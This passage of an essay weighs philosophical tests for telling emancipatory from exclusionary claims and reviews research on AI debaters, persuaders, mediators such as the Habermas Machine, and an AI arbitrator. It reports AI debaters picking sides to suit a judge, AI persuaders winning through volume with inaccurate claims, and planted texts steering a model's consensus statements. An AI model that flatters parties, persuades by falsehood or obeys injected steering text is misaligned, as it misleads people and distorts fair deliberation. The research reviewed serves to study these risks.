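All of those experiments used questions with a known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. The researchers first recorded which side each of four models consistently took, and treated this as the model's belief. Another model then judged the debates. The researchers could measure which side persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge was right.

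Models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had taken beforehand. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a slaveholder who believes in his own superiority isn't lying when he defends slavery, so even if sincere arguments are more persuasive, they aren't necessarily right. The judge model may also have favoured the debaters' prior positions from the start, since developers train both on similar text.

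The second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns, much like the last speaker in Thibaut and Walker's experiment. When researchers let a model choose its side and described the judge as someone with opposing values, the model tended to pick the side that would suit the judge.

An AI judge could be easy to sway on such questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models to reward their own moral arguments made them decisive but easily swayed. Such a judge might give firm verdicts that a slightly different argument would have reversed.

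### When one side argues better

Persuasive skill can distort a contest much as leverage does, by helping whoever has more of it, but it isn't leverage because it imposes no burden on anyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how large this advantage can be. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, people discussed British policies or a charity with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance.

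The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

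AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed. Under that limit, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up.

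This is a reason to doubt that a better case will persuade people by itself, at least when it is better because it gets the facts right. But the study did not compare better and worse causes. It also resembled the single-adviser sessions more than a debate, because nobody argued back. If both sides had equally capable AI, their skill might cancel out and merit might matter more.

Equal access would be hard to guarantee. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could bias a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Length limits should help, since they removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But they would not fully protect an honest debater, because an opponent can make five false claims in 100 words and leave the honest debater too little room to refute them.

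### Moral disputes without an answer key

Many moral disputes include factual claims that advocates could test. Condorcet feared that freed slaves would form vengeful mobs, and American immigration restrictionists cited army intelligence tests. Opponents with access to the evidence and a guaranteed hearing might have exposed such errors sooner. The COVID-19 results suggest that this can work even with people who hold strong views, although the 7-point gain was modest.

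Courts also offer a hearing to people with little leverage. The runaway slave in the 1772 case had no vote, but with Sharp's help he could win by convincing a judge. The organisers of a debate could similarly appoint advocates for children, future generations or would-be immigrants. These groups could not choose or dismiss their advocates, so they would depend on others to pay the advocates and make sure their work was thorough.

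*A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2019) explains that Thibaut and Walker later thought an inquisitorial procedure suited disputes about what is true and an adversarial one suited conflicts of interest. Moral disputes usually involve both, so neutral investigators might establish the facts before advocates argue about how to weigh the interests at stake. But people may still disagree about whose interests count, which no document can prove.

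An advocate who wants to win will appeal to values the judge already holds. The AI debaters did this when they chose sides to suit the judge, and abolitionists did it when they appealed to British honour. An advocate facing a panel of slaveholders would therefore leave the slaveholders' belief in their own superiority unchallenged. A varied panel would be less likely to share the same prejudice, but someone has to choose its members, and that choice may decide the result.

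Without an answer key, researchers can still check whether a verdict depends on things that should be irrelevant. For example, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far arguments sway AI judges on legal questions where experts are likely to disagree, and whether the judges systematically favour particular parties. In a moral debate, researchers could reverse the order of speakers or have the debaters swap sides. If the verdict changes, it depended partly on the speaking order or the debaters' skill. If it stays the same, it may be justified, or the judge may have held the same prejudice throughout.

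## Tests for telling emancipatory from exclusionary claims

Researchers can check an AI debate by making the debaters swap sides. Moral philosophers have long tested claims in a similar way, by asking claimants to imagine swapping places with the people their demand affects. This test and several related ones may help sort emancipatory from exclusionary claims without looking at who won, but each has a typical way of failing.

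### Swapping places

The British philosopher R. M. Hare based the universalizability test on the meaning of the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains his argument with a chain of debts. Suppose Alice owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carol, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. Ben can say "I'll have Alice jailed" without accepting any rule for other creditors. But if he says he ought to have her jailed, he accepts a rule for every creditor in his position, including Carol, and he is unlikely to want Carol to jail him. Even if Ben owed nobody anything, the rule would still cover the imaginary case in which he is in Alice's position.

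Imaginary cases matter because people can write a self-serving rule in general terms. The US immigration quota formula of 1924 was the same for every country it covered, but few of its supporters would have accepted it for an imaginary case in which they were Italians hoping to join a brother in New York.

Some people would accept even that. Hare called them fanatics, because they care so much about an ideal that they would apply it against themselves. A segregationist might sincerely say that if he turned out to have a black grandparent, he too should sit at the back of the bus. In 1963 Hare conceded that his argument could not persuade such a person. He later argued that anyone who fully imagines a victim's suffering will want, as strongly as the victim does, not to suffer that way in the victim's place. The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* points out that fanaticism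 remains an option if this claim is false. It seems possible to imagine a punishment vividly and still think one would deserve it.

People often support rules that exclude themselves, even though fanatics may be rare. The women who campaigned against women's suffrage pass Hare's test, because they accepted for themselves the exclusion they wanted to impose on other women.

The test can also be too hard on people with a just complaint. *When does self-interest distort moral belief?* (Smyth 2023) describes a woman who has long accepted her partner's violence because she half believes that a man has the right to control her. After one attack she flees and realises that he has no right to do this to her. Smyth argues that her new belief is justified even if she has not yet thought about anyone else. He also cites the historian Samuel Moyn's finding that anticolonial movements mostly demanded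 sovereignty for their own people and rarely appealed to universal human rights. So it is better to ask whether a claimant's rule could apply to everyone than whether the claimant has said that it does.

### Reasons for the people who bear the cost

A claim fails the reciprocity test if the claimants demand something that they deny to others, or that they could not justify to the people it would burden. The philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to propose only terms that others could reasonably accept as free and equal people, not because they were manipulated or pressured by their weaker position. The philosopher Rainer Forst adds that people may not assume that others share their values and interests. This second requirement rules out the claims of most fanatics. The segregationist can accept his rule for himself, but he can't justify it to black passengers who reject his ideal. Similarly,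 the anti-suffragists could not assume that other women shared their view of what was good for women.

The usual difficulty is deciding what counts as "reasonably". Slave owners lost a great deal through emancipation, and they refused to accept it. Rawls and Forst can say that the refusal was unreasonable, because the owners claimed a power over others that they would never have granted others over themselves. That is surely right, but in less obvious cases people who disagree about a demand will also disagree about whether refusing it is reasonable.

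Rawls and Forst may also disagree about who is owed a justification. Rawls had fellow citizens in mind, while Forst includes everyone a norm affects. An immigration restrictionist who offers fair terms to every American but no justification to foreigners could pass Rawls's test and fail Forst's.

### Parity, inclusion and individuality

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser tests claims by their effect on "parity of participation". According to Zurn's *Identity or Status?* (2003), Fraser thinks justice requires arrangements that let all adult members of society deal with each other as peers. This requires that people have enough material resources to be independent and have a voice, and that institutions express equal respect for everyone and give them an equal opportunity to earn esteem.

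Fraser's standard does not depend on whether the victims feel wronged. Under it, a legal definition of rape that rests on stereotypes about women can count as unjust even if most women have not noticed the harm. For the same reason, the large petition against women's suffrage would not have changed her verdict. The standard also rules out demands from racist groups, though Zurn notes that rival theories can rule them out too.

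He doubts, however, that parity can settle harder disputes, such as whether public schools may separate girls from boys, without some view of what makes a life good. Fraser had also not yet explained which claim should come first when two claims to parity conflict. On the Rand, white miners who faced pay cuts and dismissal could say they were losing their independence, but the colour bar they demanded denied Black miners resources and respect. The result of the test therefore depends on whether one applies it to the white miners' grievance, which passes, or to their remedy, which fails.

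Unlike Fraser, the German philosopher Axel Honneth starts from the claim that people need recognition from others to develop self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem. He counts a change as progress if it includes more people in existing forms of recognition or lets people gain recognition for more of their individuality, and the repeal of laws against gay sex did both.

Zurn objects that Honneth's theory, though meant to apply to everyone, favours ways of life that aim at individual fulfilment in this world. A religious community that values obedience and self-denial may not want what his criteria measure. Inclusion and individuality also do not always increase together. Some women in the Ku Klux Klan found a political voice and came to resent men's control, so their individuality grew in a movement that wanted less inclusion for Catholics and Jews.

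### When an advantage explains a belief

These tests all depend on a claim's content or effects. Smyth's principle also depends on why people believe the claim. Philosophers often treat any influence of self-interest as a distortion, but that would discredit the woman who fled her partner as well as a chief executive whose enjoyment of his fortune leads him to think he deserves it. Under Smyth's narrower rule, a moral belief that supports someone's advantage over others loses justification to the extent that the advantage, whether enjoyed or hoped for, explains why that person holds the belief.

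A belief can support domination directly, as the belief that slavery is just does, or indirectly. For example, a customer might think it is permissible to shout at a waitress for bringing the wrong order. He isn't claiming any lasting power over her, but given how restaurants work, he will briefly dominate her by shouting. If he believes shouting is permissible because he looks forward to the feeling of dominating her, his belief is unjustified.

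| Believer | Advantage the belief supports | What explains the belief | Does self-interest distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master who thinks slavery is just | The master's power over slaves | Enjoying that power | Yes |
| Rebel who thinks slavery is unjust | None, if the rebel wants no slaves | Suffering under slavery | No |
| Enslaved person who thinks slavery is just | The master's power over slaves | The safety that comes from submission | No |

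The third verdict is surprising. The enslaved person gains something by accepting slavery, but it isn't the advantage that the belief supports. Smyth adds that the belief may still be unjustified, because the enslaved person probably picked it up from masters who had no justification for it.

The principle depends on the premise that the advantages of social power do not justify themselves. Smyth does not defend this premise, but he thinks hardly anyone denies it. Even Aristotle, who defended slavery, argued that it was better for the slaves too.

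The principle's main practical weakness is that we rarely know why someone holds a belief. It helps to check whether the belief changes when the advantage does. Northern whites' support for civil rights, for example, weakened when reforms reached their own neighbourhoods, which suggests their advantage partly explained their beliefs about housing. The principle also tests the believer rather than the claim, so it gives no reason to discount the view of a scholar who has nothing to gain from slavery and defends it after reading Aristotle.

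### A nativist who blames the elite

A nativist may say that he is more like the rebel than the master, because he is defending himself against employers and politicians who brought in cheap labour without asking people like him. Denis Kearney said much the same about California's landowners and railroad companies.

Smyth does not discuss this case, but his principle suggests separating two of the nativist's beliefs. One is that a small elite should not decide such matters alone. This belief supports no advantage over anyone, so the nativist's interest in it does not weaken its justification. The other is that the government should keep foreigners out, or give natives the better jobs, which supports an advantage over foreigners. If the nativist holds this second belief because he has that advantage or hopes to gain it, the belief loses justification, and the elite's bad behaviour does not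 restore it.

One way to test whether a nativist is opposing the elite or seeking an advantage over foreigners is to offer him a remedy that would cost only the elite, such as equal wages for native and foreign workers at the employers' expense. The socialist editor Joseph McDonnell proposed something close to this in 1878. If the nativist accepts, the elite probably was his target. If he still wants the foreigners gone, he may want the advantage, be attached to a familiar neighbourhood, or have false beliefs about crime. False beliefs would also weaken his case, but for a different reason.

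The nativist can also borrow an argument from Smyth about the common view that people may put themselves and their loved ones ahead of distant strangers in need. Critics suspect that comfortable people believe this because it suits them. Smyth replies that almost every known culture, including many of the poorest, gives priority to close relatives, so wealth is unlikely to be the main cause of the belief. The nativist can add that both rich and poor countries put their own citizens first.

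This reply partly supports modest limits on immigration. It defends them less well than it defends favouring one's own family, because a government uses force to keep people from jobs that employers would give them, whereas a parent who spends money on her own child forces nobody. It does not justify the belief that Italians are inferior to Germans, which most cultures do not share and which supported the advantage that the 1924 quotas protected.

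### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi wants to judge social change without first deciding what a good society looks like. In *Précis*, Jaeggi (2025) argues that societies move away from problems rather than towards a known goal, just as the inventor of the wheel was not trying to build a racing car. She sees progress as a process in which a society solves problems, learns from its crises and improves its ways of learning. She sees regression as "a systematically blocked process of experience or learning". She cares more about how a change happens than about its result, partly because theories with a fixed goal have led Europeans to treat other societies as backward and to justify colonial rule.

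The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected in 2025 that opponents of immigration also claim to have learned. Supporters of Donald Trump or of the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, would say that their countries tried mass immigration, that it damaged social unity, and that tight restrictions apply the lesson. Fuerstein thinks they are badly mistaken, but his explanation relies on facts about immigration and moral views about how to treat people, neither of which comes from the idea of learning alone. The same difficulty arises with Laurie Pritchett's restrained policing in Albany, Georgia, which solved a problem and made segregation last longer as a result.

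A defender of Jaeggi can reply that people learn only if they stay open to experience that counts against their conclusions. Congress kept the 1924 immigration quotas long after Carl Brigham withdrew his claims about immigrants' intelligence. That looks like blocked learning, which counts against the law whatever one thinks of borders.

The reply works less well against a restrictionist who accepts every fact and still prefers a country that changes slowly. A critic can fault him only by saying that the experience of would-be immigrants should count too, which is a moral judgment about whose interests matter.

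*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal process as a conversation in which everyone affected takes part, well informed and with sympathy for the others as equals. Would-be immigrants would be included, so the process could distinguish their claims from the nativist's, but only because equality is one of its rules. It can also overlook oppressed people who have learned to accept their position, since they may never complain. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review their restrictions from time to time even when nobody objects.

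### Do the tests assume liberal values?

Conservatives can object that equality is itself in dispute. Many traditions give special authority to husbands, elders or priests, and someone who accepts that authority may see no reason why every arrangement should treat people as peers. On this view, hierarchy fails the tests only because liberals designed them to rule it out.

The objection is partly right. Smyth endorses the philosopher Karen Jones's rule that a test of moral beliefs should not rely on moral claims that serious rival theories dispute. Fraser's and Honneth's standards clearly break this rule if traditionalism counts as a serious rival. Fuerstein accepts that his standard is liberal. He follows John Dewey in measuring progress by people's considered satisfaction with their society, counting everyone equally. He also concedes that any standard strong enough to condemn the oppression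 of women at home will rank some foreign societies below others.

But he argues that defenders of tradition face an awkward choice when a tradition makes some group miserable. They can say that the group's interests count for less, which few people now say openly, or that its members misunderstand what is good for them. The second answer often includes testable predictions. Anti-suffragists, for instance, predicted that women would lose influence once they could vote.

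Smyth's principle assumes less than the other tests. Conservatives usually defend a hierarchy by saying that it benefits everyone, which suggests that they too doubt that power justifies itself. None of these tests will persuade someone who believes that some people matter less, but a conservative who doesn't believe that can use Smyth's principle and check a movement's factual claims.

### Nine movements compared

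The table applies the tests to each movement's main demand. A demand passes Smyth's principle if it supports no advantage that would explain why its supporters believe in it. The verdicts are judgment calls, and some are close.

| Demand | Universal-izability | Reciprocity | Parity | Inclusion and individuality | Smyth's principle | Did the factual premises survive checking? | Did the outcome last once leverage shifted? |
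|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Mostly | Yes |
| Votes for workers and women | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Mostly | Yes |
| No votes for women | Pass for women | Fail | Fail | Fail | Mixed | Mostly not | No |
| Black civil rights | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | Mostly |
| Segregation | Fail, except for fanatics | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | No | No |
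| Chinese exclusion | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Mostly not | No, repealed in 1943 |
| Colour bar on the Rand | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partly | No, ended in the late 1980s |
| Quotas of 1924 | Fail | Depends on who counts | Mixed | Fail | Mixed | Mostly not | The formula no, limits on numbers yes |
| Temple on the mosque's site | Mixed | Fail | Fail | Mixed | Mixed | Partly | Too early to tell |

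The verdicts are mixed for different reasons. Most women who opposed women's suffrage were defending an advantage that belonged to men, so under Smyth's principle they are like the enslaved person who accepts slavery. But some of their leaders had influence that poorer women lacked, and may have wanted to keep it. Parity gives little guidance on foreigners, who were not members of American society, but the quotas of 1924 also marked Italian and Jewish citizens as less welcome than others. At Ayodhya, the verdict on universalizability depends on whether the temple's supporters would also back the Buddhists at Bodh Gaya. The demand fails reciprocity either way, because it required replacing the mosque instead of building beside it.

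The first four tests give the same result on most rows, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all four rest on the idea that people count equally. The column on facts is more independent, because people can check facts without first agreeing about equality.

The three emancipatory demands do better in that column, but not perfectly. British abolitionists wrongly expected slavery to die out once the slave trade ended, while the white miners on the Rand were right to fear that the owners would cut their pay. True premises don't make a demand just. Nine famous cases are also too few, and too far from a random sample, to estimate a tracking ratio.

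Short-term success is a poor way to tell the two kinds of demand apart, because every exclusionary movement in the table got what it wanted for a time, even the anti-suffragists, who wanted only to prevent a change. The table's last column is a better guide.

### Is lasting success evidence of merit?

Railton remarks that an arrangement creates new potential for unrest if it excludes interests whose "social and material basis" stays largely intact. This suggests an argument that goes further than his own. People who live under an unjust arrangement keep a reason to overturn it, so it will tend to fall when its defenders lose leverage. A just arrangement also disappoints those who lose their privileges, but their grandchildren grow up without those privileges and may not miss them much. Just arrangements should therefore survive shifts in leverage more often than unjust ones. Railton warns,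 however, against endorsing norms merely because history has produced them.

Suppose a justified outcome has a 90% chance of surviving each shift in leverage, and an unjustified one has a 60% chance.

| Shifts in leverage | Justified outcomes that survive | Unjustified outcomes that survive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 73% | 22% | 3.4 |

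These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the number of shifts matters more than the number of years. Segregation lasted for generations while few black southerners could vote, so its long survival is not evidence in its favour.

The argument has some support. Chinese exclusion ended when China was an American ally in the Second World War, and the quotas of 1924 ended after the communities they targeted gained voting power. But a pure power-shift explanation would also predict these reversals. Better evidence would be a just outcome that survived after its supporters grew weaker. Women's suffrage doesn't qualify, because women could use their votes to defend it. The end of slavery in the British colonies comes closer. Few freed people there could vote, and by 1846 British consumers wanted cheap sugar even if slaves abroad had grown it, yet Parliament never restored slavery.

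A just outcome sometimes fails, too. After the American Civil War, black men in the South won the vote. Once the federal government stopped protecting them, white southerners took it away through violence and new laws, and most black southerners did not get it back until the 1960s.

According to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Kitcher counts a change as progress if people would keep it through an endless series of fair conversations. This hypothetical test avoids the problem of power, but nobody can observe such a series, so a change's survival in real politics is at best a rough substitute for it.

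The most serious flaw is in Railton's condition that the excluded interests keep their social and material basis. A group cannot protest once its enemies have expelled or destroyed it. Between 1609 and 1614 Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, Christians descended from Muslims. The expulsion outlasted every later change of power in Spain, largely because hardly any Moriscos remained there to contest it. If removing the victims raises an unjust outcome's chance of surviving each change of power from 60% to 95%, the ratio after three changes falls from 3.4 to about 0.85, and durability becomes slight evidence that an outcome is unjust.

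Destroying a building can have a similar effect. Even if Indian Muslims gain much more leverage, no government is likely to pull down the temple at Ayodhya to rebuild the mosque, so the temple's survival will be weak evidence about the merit of the claim.

A historian can reduce the problem by counting an outcome as durable only if the people who lost are still present and free to object. This test rightly excludes the expulsion of the Moriscos, but durability then can't help us judge the wrongs that left the fewest survivors.

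## AI systems as mediators and judges between groups

Waiting to see whether an outcome lasts does little for people living under an unjust norm now. An impartial judge could in principle hear their claim immediately and ignore how much trouble they can cause. Philosophers have long imagined such a judge when thinking about morality, and some now suggest that AI could play part of the role. They hope to keep the information that contestation supplies without letting a side win because it is stronger.

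### From the ideal observer to the fair treatment of claims

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral statements are about how an ideal observer would react. Saying that slavery is wrong, for instance, roughly means that such an observer would disapprove of it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the qualities Firth required. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all these facts at once, has no stake in the outcome, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The observer has to know all the non-moral facts because choosing which ones are relevant would already require a moral view.

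No human being fits this description, but software could come closer in some respects. Giubilini and Savulescu describe an advisor that would ask users about their values, gather the facts and rank the options by how well they fit those values. It might, for example, find a restaurant for someone who cares about animal welfare. Unlike Firth's observer, it takes its moral standard from the user, which Giubilini and Savulescu think is necessary to respect the user's autonomy.

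This limitation is serious in a dispute between groups. An advisor could have told a planter that slaves kept escaping, or that owning people contradicted his republican principles, as William Henry Brisbane read in a textbook chapter. But if the planter sincerely gave the advisor the premise that Africans count for less, the advisor would help him act on it more consistently.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose building human moral judgment into AI while guarding against ignorance, confusion and bias, using kidney allocation as their test case. This should work well when people agree on what counts as a bias. A doctor who unknowingly favours patients of his own race would probably want the software to correct him. The planter, however, would not accept that his premise was a bias.

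In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reject the common proposals that AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. They think these goals give too little guidance when a system serves several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify its actions to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. This resembles the reciprocity test and has the same difficulty about who is owed a justification. A process that British voters thought fair in 1780 would have included enslaved people only if someone had already decided that their interests counted.

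### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested AI mediation on a large scale. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts terms the parties may refuse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

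Usually five people take part. Each privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which participants rank again.

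The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs, so a draft that most of the group ranks first always wins. Suppose three people rate drafts A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 out of 10, while the other two rate them at 0, 8 and 10. A wins by three votes to two, although B has a higher average rating (8.6 to A's 6). A rule based on average ratings would choose B, but the three could then make A win by pretending to hate B. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk of exaggeration as a reason to prefer rankings. But rankings ignore how much each person has at stake, so any extra protection for a minority has to come from the drafting and the criticisms.

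### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received a bonus for each of their statements that the others preferred to the machine's.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Whose statement did participants prefer? | The machine's 56% of the time, the human's 44% |
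| Did they prefer the revised statement to the first one? | Yes, 64–68% of the time |
| How many groups were unanimous? | 22.8% before, 38.6% after (first main cohort) |
| How much weight did minority opinions get? | 29% in first statements, 36% in revised ones |
| Which side gained members? | The majority in 29–32% of rounds, the minority in 20–26% |

The preference for the machine is modest. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements. The machine's statements were also longer, though participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

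Groups moved closer together after using the machine, but not after participants only read each other's opinions. A similar shift occurred in rounds that the human mediator won, so private mediation may matter more than AI.

People with the less popular view made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions got at least that much weight, which is one encouraging sign. The majority still tended to grow, but the researchers found no sign that seeing more statements on the majority's side caused this.

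The machine removed most of the leverage that distorts ordinary contests, because nobody in these groups could strike, boycott or riot. But a large group still counted for more than a small one, and an opinion's merit affected its weight only if it persuaded someone. In a group of four planters and one enslaved person, the enslaved person's opinion might get a fifth of the weight, or somewhat more after a round of criticism. The result could easily resemble the apprenticeship law of 1833. Splitting the difference is sensible when both sides have a reasonable claim, but here it would produce an unjust outcome even if the machine worked as designed.

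People excluded from a deliberation may sometimes do better than this suggests. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Those still waiting to enter had no part in the assembly and no way to put pressure on it. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the same process could reduce support in another group.

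### Critics, later tests and real uses

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If every participant believed that immigrants lower wages, the group statement would probably repeat the mistake.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) questions what the agreement means. Participants may have reasoned their way to a shared view, or the system may have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The comparison with people who only read each other's opinions shows that the statements had some effect on participants' positions, but not whether they did so through reasoning, since pleasant wording could also make people feel closer. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe says that Habermas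 himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that aims at agreement could be worse than an open quarrel for a group with a just complaint, since the status quo continues while everyone approves a mild statement about it.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the same method with a different language model. Generating more drafts did not clearly help, as the method scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty on a measure of how well the statement suits each participant, where lower is better. A simpler way of choosing among drafts did better. The paper used automatic scores instead of human ratings, and its model lacked the special training that DeepMind gave its own, so the result casts more doubt on copies of the machine than on the original.

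In the system discussed in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 article, the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English, which would distort their votes without their knowledge. The system also assumes that participants report their opinions sincerely, but they might not if a real policy depended on the outcome.

A second problem arises if AI mediation is meant to replace contestation altogether. Slaves who fled to the North were believable partly because of the risk they took. Typing a paragraph takes little effort and carries little risk, so a privileged group can describe a small loss as a catastrophe. An AI mediator can collect far more testimony than a protest can present, but it has less evidence about which testimony to believe.

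The same article suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, merging the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then merging the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if a tenth of the residents share a grievance and each table has just one of them, every table might treat the complaint as an individual oddity. Nobody at a later stage would then see that a hundred people shared it, whereas a protest march would make their number obvious.

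Governments have begun to try AI-assisted deliberation. The Stanford Daily reports that a Stanford laboratory launched a platform, DELiberationIO, in Washington, DC, to help the city's government learn what residents want. Micah Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks such platforms can extend structured discussion from dozens of people to tens of thousands, but that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern the tools. A government that only consults people can also ignore what they say, much as southern segregationists were willing to let people talk indefinitely.

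### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

An AI adjudicator would go further and issue a binding decision. The closest working example is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025. Its notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the system to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer, notes that both parties must opt in.

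The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with advice from human arbitrators. The system analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award. According to Construction Owners' *AAA Launches AI Tool for Construction Disputes*, both parties must validate the AI's responses before these become final, so they can catch misunderstandings. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the binding award. The parties then have little recourse, because American courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias, and generally not because the arbitrator misjudged the facts.

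Legally, then, a person still decides, although a busy arbitrator may find it easier to approve a fluent draft than to rethink the case. The more important limits concern the kind of dispute. A builder and a client have already agreed in their contract on much of the standard that the arbitrator applies. They also chose arbitration, whereas a privileged group that benefits from the existing norm has no reason to. And learning from past awards makes sense only if most of them were sound. For example, a system trained on the rulings of colonial courts would have learned to enforce slavery.

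### Are the models impartial?

An AI system can favour one side even when it has no property at stake. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave language models 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and compared how well their summaries covered each opinion. Every model did worse on opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority. The Habermas Machine had a more favourable result, perhaps because a statement for five people has to leave out much less than a summary of 1,000 opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that summaries can also depend on the order in which a model receives the contributions. A group might therefore gain just by submitting its opinions at the right time.

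Participants can try to exploit a mediator too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) took opinions from a 2023 British experiment and added texts designed to push a model's consensus statement in a chosen direction. Ordinary models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was evenly divided and when the added text read like a rational instruction. They were also easier to push towards the positions of conservative parties that support the union of Great Britain than towards those of left-wing parties that want independence. Models that reasoned before answering resisted better. Skill at writing such texts could therefore become a new advantage that is less visible than picketing.

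Flattery is a particular danger for a mediator that deals with each party in private. The mediator could tell both the landlord and the tenant that they are being reasonable, and neither would discover the contradiction. The AI debaters that chose positions to suit their judge showed a related tendency. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that fair procedure may conflict with people's wish for validation, and recommends judging these systems by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

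Researchers can test for both kinds of bias by swapping the parties. They could give a model the same land dispute twice, exchanging the words "Hindu" and "Muslim" but leaving the record of who used the site unchanged. If the model favors the same religion both times, it is biased. To test for flattery, they could keep the facts the same and change only which party is asking.

A model could pass both tests and still apply an unjust rule. For example, it might always return runaway slaves to their owners, whatever the names or nationalities of either. Swapping those details would not reveal the prejudice, because it is in how the rule treats owners and slaves. Exposing it requires asking whether anyone should own another person, and the model's answer will depend partly on the human writing it learned from.

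### What would an AI of 1780 have said about slavery?

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts, which makes this question partly testable. The Decoder describes Talkie, a model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from before 1931. Its output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on English text from before 1900. Neither model can represent views on slavery in 1780, because by 1900 abolition had won and people were writing about slavery with that knowledge.

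If a model had been trained only on text written up to 1780, that text would have included some good arguments against slavery, such as those of Quakers and Granville Sharp, along with laws, newspapers and commercial records that treated slaves as property. Asked what most people thought, the model would probably have described slavery as normal. It might also have argued for abolition when asked, but a model that can argue either side on request is not much use as a judge.

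It would also have lacked much of the evidence that contestation was about to produce. Ottobah Cugoano published his book in 1787 and Olaudah Equiano in 1789, and the first wave of mass petitions reached Parliament in 1788. Few enslaved people could write, and fewer could publish. An AI system could have interviewed them only if someone had forced their owners, who controlled access to the plantations, to let it in.

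Talkie could already help with later cases. Researchers could ask it about the immigration quotas of 1924, the colour bar in South Africa or laws against homosexuality, and see whether it repeats the opinions of its time or rejects them when it works through the arguments step by step. The chat version may have absorbed modern values, however, because its makers trained it partly with another language model as judge. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. If the model condemned the quotas, it might be copying dissent from its sources, and if it defended them, a more capable model might still have reasoned better.

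Today's models were trained on text shaped by past movements' victories, so a model's approval of a movement that won is not independent evidence that the movement was right. Models may also accept present wrongs that later generations will find obvious.

### Judge, mediator, screener or advocate

AI could take several roles in a dispute, each involving a different use of information and power. A judge would decide the dispute, and a mediator would propose a settlement. A screener would check claims for false premises or for demands that fail tests such as reciprocity, and an advocate would argue for one group.

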